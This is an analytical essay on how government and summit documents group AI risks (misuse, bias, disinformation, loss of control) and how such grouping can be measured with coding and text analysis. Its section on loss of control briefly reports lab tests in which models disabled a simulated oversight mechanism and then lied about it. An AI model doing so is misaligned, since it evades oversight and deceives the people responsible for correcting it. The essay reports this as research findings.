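# How official AI documents group risks together, and what the grouping does to priorities

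## The risks, the labels and the documents

Since Canada published the first national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) in 2017, governments have produced many strategies, summit declarations, United Nations resolutions, and frameworks and laws for the companies that build AI. Most of these documents mention dangers. A hiring program that marks down women, a forged recording of a president and an AI system that its owners cannot switch off have little in common beyond the technology, but official texts often list them together under a heading such as "AI safety" or "trustworthy AI".

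Merging means placing two or more classes of harm under one label, list or duty, so that the document does not rank them or treat them separately. Separating means giving one class of harm its own text, duty or institution. Merging may help governments agree, but it may also draw attention away from the gravest dangers. Testing either idea requires careful use of terms, because the definitions of both the harms and the labels shift.

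### Four risk categories and a measure of size

A risk category is a named class of harm from AI. Misuse is harm that people deliberately use AI to cause, and cyberattacks are a well-documented example. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were already using general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task) in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, an ability that is useful to both attackers and defenders.

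Bias is unequal treatment of different groups of people, or unequal accuracy across them, whether or not anyone intends it. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that a program widely used in American health care used past spending to estimate medical need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program scored Black patients as healthier than they were.

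Disinformation is false content that people spread on purpose. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Disinformation is a kind of misuse, though many official texts list it separately.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop them. The nearest examples come from laboratory tests described by Bengio and colleagues, in which researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. This behavior is one component of loss of control, but the researchers could still end the test at any time. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time could not bring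 about the full scenario, and that experts disagreed widely about whether later systems would.

| Category | Usual cause | Who suffers | Time scale | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person with a harmful aim | The target, or a whole population | Sudden | Limits on access, refusal of dangerous requests, monitoring |
| Bias | Skewed data or a careless design choice | Members of particular groups | Already under way, one decision at a time | Tests of results by group, better data, a right of appeal |
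| Disinformation | A person with a political or commercial aim | Voters, audiences, the people imitated | Days for one campaign, years for the loss of trust | Detection tools, platform rules, fines |
| Loss of control | An AI system pursuing a goal that nobody intended | Possibly everyone | Unknown, perhaps irreversible | Research on AI goals, oversight, narrow permissions |

The remedies for different risks can also conflict. Publishing a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) lets outside researchers examine it for bias, but it also makes safeguards against misuse easier to remove, and the developer cannot recall the model afterwards. A duty to make AI "safe and fair" does not settle whether a developer should publish the weights.

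"Catastrophic risk" refers to harm of a certain size, such as mass casualties or a lasting loss of human control, whatever the cause. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes property losses above $1 billion, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* lists the only incidents that qualify: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; an autonomous cyberattack or serious crime; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The legal term therefore covers both misuse and loss of control, but it excludes a biased medical program, however many patients it harms.

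*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets a much higher threshold for catastrophe and counts far more kinds of harm. For the paper, 272 experts rated 24 risks in a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. Assuming no new measures against AI risk, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level by late 2030. The average was 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, but also 18.0% for the concentration of power and 12.8% for false information.

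These numbers are averages of opinion, and Saeri and colleagues themselves warn that their thresholds may not be equivalent. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage but killed far fewer than a million people. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The study does show that informed people do not confine catastrophe to weapons and runaway machines. They also disagree about priorities. When each expert picked three top concerns, only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice. A government that declines to rank its list of dangers may be avoiding the question, but it may also be reporting expert opinion fairly accurately.

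### The umbrella labels

An umbrella label is a term that covers several risk categories. Four such labels appear often in official documents, and they have different origins.

"AI safety" began as a researchers' term. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by a group from Google, OpenAI and two universities, used it for accidents in which machine-learning systems cause harm their designers did not intend. The term entered diplomacy with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and by then its meaning had broadened. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm through either malicious misuse or malfunction. The *International AI Safety Report* has also changed its scope while keeping its title. The January 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. The February 2026 edition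 left them out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and to complement other assessments.

The term "trustworthy AI" spread largely from Europe. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines under that name in April 2019, calling for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. A month later, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted principles with similar language. Fairness, privacy and transparency were central to the term from the start. "Responsible AI" comes more from companies, several of which published principles for their own conduct in the late 2010s. It describes how an organisation behaves, so it can cover nearly any harm the organisation might cause.

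"Systemic risk" is the easiest of the four labels to misread. Financial regulators used it for the danger that one bank's failure would bring down the rest. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, keeps some of that sense. It applies the term to risks that arise from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, rather than directly from what the models can do, and its leading example is job losses. The European Union's AI Act applies the term to risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk that a model could help a novice make a pathogen is therefore systemic under the Act, but the report classes it as malicious use. Counting how often the phrase appears, without checking which definition applies, mixes different kinds of risk.

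### What each kind of document can bind anyone to do

A national strategy is a government's statement of its own plans. It can direct ministries and announce programmes, but it puts no legal duty on companies. Its funding usually depends on a later budget, and the next government can drop it.

Summit declarations record what the attending governments are willing to say together. They are not treaties and no court enforces them, so a signatory that does nothing afterwards risks embarrassment at most. They can still lead to further work. The *International AI Safety Report* exists because the governments at Bletchley wanted a shared body of evidence. Resolutions of the UN General Assembly, where each member state has one vote, can show broad support, but they are only recommendations, and a state can ignore them without breaking international law. The Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted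 to AI in March 2024, without a vote.

A regulator's framework may be voluntary or binding, and the word "framework" doesn't indicate which. Companies can disregard the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework unless a contract or another law requires them to follow it. SB 53 is binding, and Mayer Brown explains that it requires large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

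Signatories can add bias to a declaration that already mentions bioweapons with one more line of text, but adding it to the definition in a statute creates assessments, deadlines and possible penalties, and the companies concerned will fight over it. A finding about declarations may therefore not apply to laws.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Comparing such documents requires a list of risks that does not come from any one of them. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), a group led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built one in *The AI Risk Repository*. They copied each risk from published classifications into a database, keeping the original wording, and sorted the results. The first version, of August 2024, held about 770 risk categories from 43 classifications, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The journal version, *The AI risk repository*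 (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), lists 1,725 risks from 74 classifications.

Every risk can get a place in two separate taxonomies. The causal taxonomy asks who or what brings the harm about (a human or an AI system), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment, with an "other" option for unclear cases. The domain taxonomy sorts by the kind of hazard or harm. It has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains, in the current version on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* page:

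1. discrimination and toxicity
2. privacy and security
3. misinformation
4. malicious actors
5. human-computer interaction
6. socioeconomic and environmental harm
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

Slattery and colleagues set out to make one common frame of reference but ended up with two classifications, because the existing ones answered different questions. Some explained how, when or why a danger arises, with categories such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake". Others listed particular hazards, such as "Noisy Training Data". The broad causes were too vague to sort the specific hazards, and the lists of hazards had no place for the broad causes. For example, a model may produce toxic output because a developer trained it on toxic text before release, or because a user deliberately drew it out afterwards. A single list would have to leave out either the type of harm or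 its cause.

Official lists of AI risks mix different kinds of categories without acknowledgment. In "misuse, bias and catastrophic risk", misuse describes an intention, bias a type of harm, and catastrophic risk a size. The categories overlap, so a reader cannot tell whether an AI-assisted bioweapon belongs under misuse, catastrophic risk or both.

The repository's categories also overlap. Disinformation fits both the misinformation domain and the one for malicious actors, and Slattery and colleagues deal with this by filing each risk under the single most relevant heading, usually on one coder's judgement. Loss of control has no heading of its own. The closest subdomains are "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" and "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", in the seventh domain, and "loss of human agency and autonomy", in the fifth. Neither taxonomy includes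 severity, so anyone who wants to measure attention to catastrophic risk must first decide which subdomains to count, and that choice can determine the result.

In the database, the ranking of risks depends on whether one counts documents or individual risks. In the version with 65 source documents, unfair discrimination appears in 63% of the documents but makes up only 6% of the individual risks. AI pursuing its own goals appears in 48% of the documents and makes up 7% of the risks. The average document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains and none covers more than 19, so a government strategy that leaves out half the list still covers more than the average document. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has also applied the domain taxonomy to about 1,000 governance documents, mostly American.

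### The coalition claim and the dilution claim

The coalition claim is that merging risk categories brings more governments or groups to support a text. The test is to compare a declaration with a hypothetical version that has the same host and commitments but covers fewer risk categories or treats them separately. A long list of signatories is weak evidence by itself, since the host may have invited more countries or asked less of them. The claim would be stronger if a government that refused a narrow draft signed once the drafters had added its own concern, or if broader texts drew more support than narrow ones of similar strength and with similar invitations. It would be weaker if narrow texts did just as well, or if governments withdrew because of an added category.

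The dilution claim is that merging risk categories reduces the attention or resources given to catastrophic risk. Attention and resources need separate tests. Attention share, the fraction of a document's risk mentions that go to one category, can fall just because other categories are added. If 10 of a text's 20 risk mentions are about catastrophe, adding 20 mentions of bias and disinformation cuts catastrophe's share from 50% to 25%, even with everything about catastrophe left in place. Better evidence of dilution would be passages on catastrophic risk that shrink or disappear as the list grows, or an institute that moves staff and money to other work after its remit widens. The claim would be weakened if budgets and duties for catastrophic risk held steady or rose under a broad label, or if a comparable narrow text led to no more action than the broad one.

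Grouping risks together can widen a coalition and still dilute the effort of its most committed members. For example, 10 governments might sign a declaration on weapons and loss of control alone, while 50 might sign one that also covered jobs, bias and disinformation. If the original 10 then each spent half as much on catastrophic risk as they would have under the narrower declaration, total spending on it would still rise if the other 40 together spent more than the 10 had cut.

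## How a document merges risks in its wording

A draft law might contain these two sentences: "Developers must test new models for help with making pathogens. Employers must check hiring software for bias every year." A reader can see who has to act and on which harm. At least five kinds of rewording would merge the two risks, and each would lose different information.

### Five devices

The simplest way to merge risks is to use an umbrella label, as in "Developers and employers must make sure that AI is safe." This sentence mentions neither pathogens nor bias. The duty may cover both, only one, or many other risks, so the reader has to look for a definition. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order, later revoked by President Trump, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development of AI. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development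 and Use*, an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, the order also dealt with privacy, algorithmic discrimination and labour disruption. The three adjectives in the title give no indication that the order covers jobs. However, the body of the order gave workers, civil rights and privacy a section each, so the risks were merged only in the title.

An unranked list names each risk, as in "Developers and employers must address bias and help with making pathogens." A reader can tell which risks the duty covers, but not which matters more, how good the evidence is for each, or who has to deal with which. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares the main frontier risks under a heading stating that their evidence and severity differ, but an unranked list doesn't show those differences. Readers may assume the first item is the most important, when the drafters may have put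 it first because nobody objected to it.

Organisations close to governments do sometimes rank risks. The newsletter issue *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank. The think tank accepted that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most human mental work), but gave the risk a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Someone who thinks the danger is closer can dispute that judgement, whereas an unranked list contains no judgement about priority to dispute.

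Drafters attach one risk to another with an amplifier clause, as in "Developers must test new models for help with making pathogens, and for ways they may amplify bias." This wording covers bias only where a new model makes it worse. It leaves out ten-year-old hiring software that scores women lower, because no new model is involved. "Amplify" also implies a comparison between the harm with the model and the harm without it, but the drafters give neither figure.

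Drafters can also group risks by cause or by severity. "Developers must prevent accidents" groups them by cause and doesn't distinguish minor accidents, such as a chatbot inventing a train time, from severe ones, such as an AI system that nobody can switch off. Grouping by severity, as in "Developers must prevent catastrophes", obscures the cause, which usually determines the remedy. For example, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers both help with a biological weapon and a model's escape. Limits on access may stop the first but do little about the second.

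The last device is a single word that covers several ideas. It resembles an umbrella label, but the author may not have meant it to be broad. The language may have only one ordinary word for all of the ideas, or an official definition may have broadened a narrow word. Either way, the reader can't tell which idea the author meant, and may not notice that there was more than one.

### The Bletchley Declaration, sentence by sentence

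Most of these devices appear in a few hundred words of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which 28 countries and the European Union agreed in November 2023. Its second sentence calls for AI that is safe and also "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", three umbrella labels that appear before the text mentions any risk. The risks fill two consecutive paragraphs, ten sentences in all.

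In the first of the ten sentences, the signatories wrote that AI poses "significant risks", including in areas of daily life such as housing, employment, transport, education, health, accessibility and justice.

The document then lists ten things that need attention: human rights, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, regulation, safety, human oversight, ethics, bias mitigation, and privacy and data protection. These items are very different in kind. Human rights and privacy are things to protect, transparency is a property of a system, regulation is a tool, and ethics is a field of study. "Safety", the word in the summit's name, comes sixth, and the signatories did not explain the order. In this passage they welcomed "the recognition" that the ten items need attention, but did not promise to act on them.

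In the next sentence, the Bletchley Declaration notes "unforeseen risks" from AI's ability to manipulate content or generate deceptive content. It then gives everything mentioned so far the same importance: "All of these issues are critically important". It affirms "the necessity and urgency of addressing them" but doesn't say whether privacy should come before deceptive content.

The second risk paragraph begins to separate the risks. It first says that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI, which the drafters defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, plus some narrow systems that could cause harm. The next sentence distinguishes kinds of harm within this group, saying that "substantial risks" may arise from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". Issues of control concern whether AI systems act as people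 intend.

Misuse and control share a sentence, an adjective and a verb, and are separated only by "or". "Issues of control" is also milder and broader than "loss of control". It could describe a system that humans have permanently lost control of, or a chatbot that ignores an instruction to keep its answers short.

The document also attributes both risks partly to the same cause, that people do not fully understand these models' capabilities and so find them hard to predict. This explains problems of control better than it explains misuse, because criminals can use a model to write malicious code even if its developer knows precisely how well it does so.

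Next, the signatories said they were "especially concerned" about such risks in two fields, cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about cases in which a frontier system might "amplify" other dangers, such as disinformation. "Especially" ranks the fields in which harm might occur, but "such risks" still covers both misuse and control. Disinformation had already appeared in the previous paragraph, as deceptive content, so it is included among both everyday and frontier risks. The wording leaves unclear whether the governments wanted it handled alongside privacy and bias or alongside cyberattacks and pathogens.

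The declaration uses the word "catastrophic" only once, in a sentence that groups risks by severity. It says the models' most significant capabilities could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". "Deliberate" covers misuse and "unintentional" covers problems of control, and "serious" and "catastrophic" apply to both. The declaration doesn't define a threshold for catastrophe or indicate which cause is more likely.

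In the last of the ten sentences, the signatories called it "especially urgent" to work on "deepening our understanding" of frontier risks and of the actions that might address them. For everyday risks such as bias, they had affirmed the urgency of "addressing" the issues. They therefore described the frontier work as more urgent, although understanding a risk is a weaker aim than addressing it.

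Readers differ on how the two paragraphs relate. On the day of the declaration, the Cambridge researcher Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, welcomed both the consensus on catastrophic harm and the list that includes human rights and bias. He warned that attention to frontier risks must not detract from work on harms that vulnerable communities already suffer. This reverses the dilution claim, since the everyday harms are the ones likely to lose attention. Bengio and colleagues treat the paragraphs as separate subjects and cite the frontier paragraph as grounds for the narrower focus of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

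Digital Watch, a website that tracks digital policy, published a copy of the declaration with added headings, titled *The Bletchley declaration on AI safety*. It puts both paragraphs on risk under the heading "Safety risks". The official version has no heading there. The added heading classes bias and privacy as safety risks, which the governments had not quite done.

The declaration separates the risks more clearly in its later commitments than in its description of them. The UK government's text sets out a shared agenda only for "frontier AI risk" and supports a research network on frontier AI safety. For the "broad range of risks", which the declaration leaves unsorted, the signatories suggested that countries might make their own "classifications and categorisations of risk based on national circumstances".

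The amplifier clause returns in a broader form, without disinformation as its example. The signatories encouraged developers to be open about their plans for dealing with harmful capabilities, in particular to prevent misuse, issues of control "and the amplification of other risks". "Other risks" could mean bias, job losses or anything else that a frontier model makes worse, so even the most focused part of the text can include every other category.

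### One Chinese word for safety and security

China signed the declaration, and its title merges risks further in Chinese because the word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In English-language writing on AI, "safety" usually refers to harm that an AI system may cause, while "security" refers to protecting a system from attackers or protecting a state. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* gives *guojia anquan* (national security) and *wangluo anquan* (cybersecurity) as everyday compounds in which the word means security. According to DigiChina, "AI *anquan*" clearly means AI safety at the international summits, but inside China the term carries both senses. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, a Chinese translator could have used *anquan* in both names.

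The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", so translators into English have to choose. It appears twice in the full Chinese title of one draft standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translates it first as the "security" in "Cybersecurity Technology" and then as "Safety". Searching the English title for "safety" therefore finds only one of the two uses.

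The choice matters because the standards use the word to cover several kinds of risk. CSET's translators describe the draft as partly about cybersecurity but mainly about content the Communist Party objects to, from pornography and hate speech to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. Another standard on generative AI, also translated by CSET, names more than 30 safety risks. Some are familiar abroad, such as algorithmic bias, disclosure of personal information and copyright infringement. Others concern a model's answers about China's political system and history. For training data, the draft in CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* also uses the word to cover protecting people's physical safety, preventing disinformation and censoring unflattering content about China.

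Observers disagree about what Chinese companies mean by *anquan*. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge whose English version promised "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace took the pledge as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers think alike about safeguards against catastrophic risk. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, disputes this in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). It points to standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025, which ten of the 17 signatories had helped to write. The standards list 31 "main" *anquan* risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. To the group, this indicates that the pledge put political security first.

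The overlap in authorship is suggestive but not conclusive. A company launching a chatbot in China has to satisfy the regulator on political content, whatever else its engineers worry about, and the same engineers may also test for dangerous capabilities. Matt Sheehan, also at Carnegie, argues that the official use of *anquan* has begun to cover international concerns, including existential ones. The word is broad enough to allow all these readings, so one has to look at a company's tests to find out which harms it has undertaken to prevent.

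### Merging under explicit headings

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* also has a broad term in its title, but the writers put most of the lost information back. Bengio and colleagues sort eight risks into three groups, mostly by cause:

- **Malicious use:** AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks
- **Malfunctions:** reliability challenges; loss of control
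- **Systemic risks:** labour market impacts; risks to human autonomy

Each of the eight risks has its own section, which covers the evidence, the gaps in it and the problems for policymakers. A reader can learn that voice-clone scams have already cost companies millions, while concern about loss of control rests more on laboratory work and forecasts. The Bletchley Declaration puts both risks in one phrase, "misuse or … issues of control", which doesn't show this difference in evidence.

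The headings do not rank the risks. Bengio and colleagues say that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe, or that governments need to act on it. Section length is not a reliable ranking either. Judging by the contents page, loss of control gets about 8 of the 51 pages on the eight risks, more than any other, while reliability and the labour market get about 5 each. But Bengio and colleagues chose to concentrate on areas that scientists understand poorly, and a poorly understood risk may need more pages than a well-documented one of the same importance.

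Grouping by cause still puts risks of very different severity together. "Malfunctions" includes both a model that makes up a fact and one that escapes all human control, and "malicious use" includes both a fake voice message and a pathogen. The groups also overlap, as the document acknowledges. It lists manipulation under malicious use, but a companion app can foster dependence without anyone intending harm, which is closer to the section on autonomy. An AI system might also manipulate people to evade oversight, which belongs with loss of control. The document handles these overlaps with cross-references, which a two-page summit declaration has little space for.

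### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

A government can also merge risks by ordering a change in wording. The order in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the change applies to letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term, but agencies are not to accept it in new material. Under a passage quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), the executive branch is to "not acknowledge the usage" of "AI" in any applicable setting.

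The order renames "artificial intelligence" as "Super Intelligence" but keeps the existing definition in federal law, which is a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A spam filter fits that definition. But Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. People who worry about loss of control most often have that kind of system in mind. The White House justified the new name by citing the technology's promise and rapid progress. Some experts find the name more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026) in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.

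The order groups technologies under one term, which also groups their harms. A federal report on "the risks of Super Intelligence" could now be about biased loan software, and a reader would have to open it to find out. The shared term could also cause confusion about proposed bans. In the first week of December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Under the order's definition, a ban on "Super Intelligence" would also cover spam filters.

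Both "SI" and "AI" are in use for now. Dickey (2026), in *AI by any other name?*, expects organisations to see "SI" in federal documents while statutes, state laws and contracts keep using "AI", and warns that the two terms may not be equivalent in every legal context. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition. Giella reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has told state agencies to keep using "AI", and Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "SI" for models close to real superintelligence. Even agencies that comply with the order mix the terms. The Department of Energy announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, but half of the 12 projects listed have "AI" in their names. Anyone who searches for only one term will miss federal documents about the same systems.

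### A scale from merging to separation

The scale below orders these cases by how much a reader can still learn about each risk, in five steps from full merging to full separation. It applies to a pair of risk categories, because one text can merge two risks and keep a third separate.

| Step | Wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Label only | One term covers both categories, and neither appears by name | Discrimination and job losses, in the title of the 2023 US executive order |
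| 2. Shared list or sentence | Both names appear, with no order of importance | Misuse and control, in the Bletchley Declaration |
| 3. Sorted text | The categories fall into different paragraphs or groups, without a full treatment of each | Bias and control, in the Bletchley Declaration |
| 4. Own section or stated rank | Each category has its own evidence and discussion, or an explicit priority | Cyberattacks and loss of control, in the report by Bengio and colleagues |
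| 5. Own duty, document or institution | One category has rules, a text or a body that the other does not share | Catastrophic risk and bias, in California's SB 53 |

An amplifier clause belongs at step 2 because it names the second risk but doesn't treat it as a risk in its own right. A single word with several meanings belongs at step 1, unless a definition or a list follows it. The step also depends on which two risks are being compared. In SB 53, bias and catastrophic risk are at step 5, but misuse and loss of control share one definition and are at step 2 at most.

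The score also depends on which part of a document is scored. The title of the 2023 US order is at step 1, and its body is at step 4. In the Bletchley Declaration's description of risks, bias and control are at step 3. Its agenda for frontier AI comes close to step 5 for control, except that the phrase "other risks" leaves room for bias. Comparisons between documents should therefore match titles with titles and commitments with commitments. The steps are ranked, but the distances between them are not measured, so an average would mean very little.

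## How merging can be measured with text analysis

In an afternoon, a careful reader can place two risks on the five-step scale for one declaration. This is too slow for several hundred documents, and other people cannot easily check one reader's judgement. Researchers therefore turn the documents into counts, using written rules that others can apply.

### From documents to data

The choice of documents limits what researchers can find. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses 684 US federal documents from the AGORA archive. These include bills as well as enacted laws, so the counts measure what officials and legislators wrote about, not which rules are in force. Anyone studying summits has to decide whether to include a host's own summary with the texts that governments signed.

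A search can also miss documents. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied which AI risks 200 of the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge. They first gathered relevant documents from 10 companies by hand, then tested search terms against them for sensitivity (the share of relevant documents that the search finds) and precision (the share of found documents that are relevant). They prioritized sensitivity because a person can remove irrelevant documents later but won't see the ones the search missed.

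The next step is to split each document into passages, whose size affects how much merging appears. In the Bletchley Declaration, counting by sentence groups misuse with control but not with bias, while counting by document groups all three. Saeri and colleagues extracted up to 2,000 characters around each search term and joined terms that were close together, which gave 7,085 passages from 528 English-language documents. That suited their question of whether a company mentioned a risk at all, but the same method would exaggerate merging, because two risks from neighbouring paragraphs could end up in one passage.

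Coders then assign each passage one or more risk categories, following written instructions, called a codebook, that must define what counts as a mention. Saeri and colleagues left out vague phrases such as "privacy concerns" unless the company linked them to AI. In one of their examples, Intel listed fairness, explainability, sustainability and privacy as factors to consider, then warned that models may amplify biases and that people can manipulate them to spread misinformation and phishing emails. The coders gave the passage two codes, one for discrimination and one for fraud and manipulation. They did not code the list of factors, and they did not give misinformation its own code. Another team could reasonably find two or three more risks in the same passage.

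To find out how far the results depend on the coder, two people code the same sample without consulting each other. The percentage of passages on which they agree is a poor guide when a category is rare, because two coders who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement. The expected share, pₑ, is how often the coders would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

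Suppose two coders check 100 passages for loss of control. Both find it in 4 and neither finds it in 90. Each also finds it in 3 passages where the other does not. They agree on 94% of the passages, but because each answered "yes" only 7% of the time, chance alone would produce agreement of 0.07² + 0.93², or about 87%. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.54. If each coder had instead found loss of control in half the passages, 94% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88.

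Real data show the same pattern. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), two coders labelled 1,482 posts with ten codes, several of them rare. They agreed 94.9% of the time on average, but kappa was only about 0.51. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that a gap between agreement and kappa need not mean poor coding. Loss of control is likely to be a rare code in most official texts, so a study should report both percent agreement and kappa.

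Kappa handles only two coders. For larger teams, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) applies Krippendorff's usual cut-offs: 0.80 or more is reliable, 0.67 to 0.79 is tentative, and anything lower is unreliable. The human coders in *Unmitigated?* had kappas from 0.43 to 0.72 when judging whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk at all, which is easier than judging which risk it acknowledged. Kappa and alpha are not identical, but on this scale those values would be tentative at best.

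### Four ways to code a passage

To use a keyword dictionary, the researcher lists words for each category, such as "deepfake" for disinformation, and a program counts them. Anyone can repeat the count exactly. But Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, point out that such rules usually gain repeatability but lose validity, meaning that they no longer measure the intended idea. A search for "loss of control" misses the Bletchley Declaration's "issues of control", while a search for "control" also finds export controls. Saeri and colleagues used 165 terms only for finding passages, and left the coding to a later step.

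**Topic models.** These programs look for groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, without a list of categories. The best known is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with probabilities. In one topic "attack" and "cyber" might be likely words, and in another "fairness" and "rights". The chance of finding word w in document d is then

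P(w | d) = Σ P(w | k) × P(k | d)

summed over all topics k. "Latent" means that nobody observes the topics directly, and the Dirichlet distribution is the mathematical description of how topics mix. The researcher chooses the number of topics. In a common version, the program first assigns every word to a topic at random. It then goes through the words many times, tending to move each one to a topic that is already common in the same document and already contains that word elsewhere. The result is a set of word lists, which people have to name.

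An early use of text analysis was to study national AI strategies. Yelizarova (2022), in *Characterizing AI Policy using Natural Language Processing*, describes a tool built by the consultancy PwC that finds topics paragraph by paragraph. Staff then agree on names for the topics. *The state's role in governing artificial intelligence* (2023) combined LDA with hand coding of 31 strategies. One of its three themes is "control", which refers to control by the state rather than loss of control over AI.

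LDA builds topics from words that occur together, which is a weakness when studying merging. If drafters always list bias and loss of control side by side, the program may put both in one topic, and the researcher then can't count them separately. A single two-page declaration also contains too few words for a stable result.

**Word embeddings.** An embedding represents a word as a long list of numbers, learned from the words that surround it in a large body of text. Words used in similar settings get similar numbers. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two lists, a and b, by the cosine of the angle between them:

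cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A similarity value near 1 means very similar use, and a value near 0 means little relation. Newer systems produce one list of numbers for a whole sentence, so a researcher can write a few model sentences about loss of control and search for others close to them. This catches paraphrases that a dictionary misses. However, words with different meanings can be used in similar ways. "Safety" and "security" appear in much the same official sentences, so their numbers will be close even where the difference matters. The researcher also has to choose a cut-off for "close", and changing it changes the counts.

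**Coding by a language model.** The researcher gives a large language model the codebook and a passage and asks which categories apply. This is the most flexible of the four methods, and recent models do it about as consistently as people. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models and three doctoral students code 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average agreement (alpha) was 0.61, and every model but the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. The students had no training or practice round, so a trained team would probably have agreed more. When the researchers rewrote one vague codebook with clearer instructions, agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, though two of the weaker models did worse with the longer text.

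In *Unmitigated?*, the model agreed with human coders at least as well as the coders agreed with one another, with kappas from 0.64 to 0.88. Saeri and colleagues also required a supporting quotation for every code, and a person reviewed the evidence before deciding whether a company acknowledged a risk. Quotations are especially useful with famous texts. A model's training data probably included the Bletchley Declaration, for example, and the model may code what people have written about it rather than the text itself.

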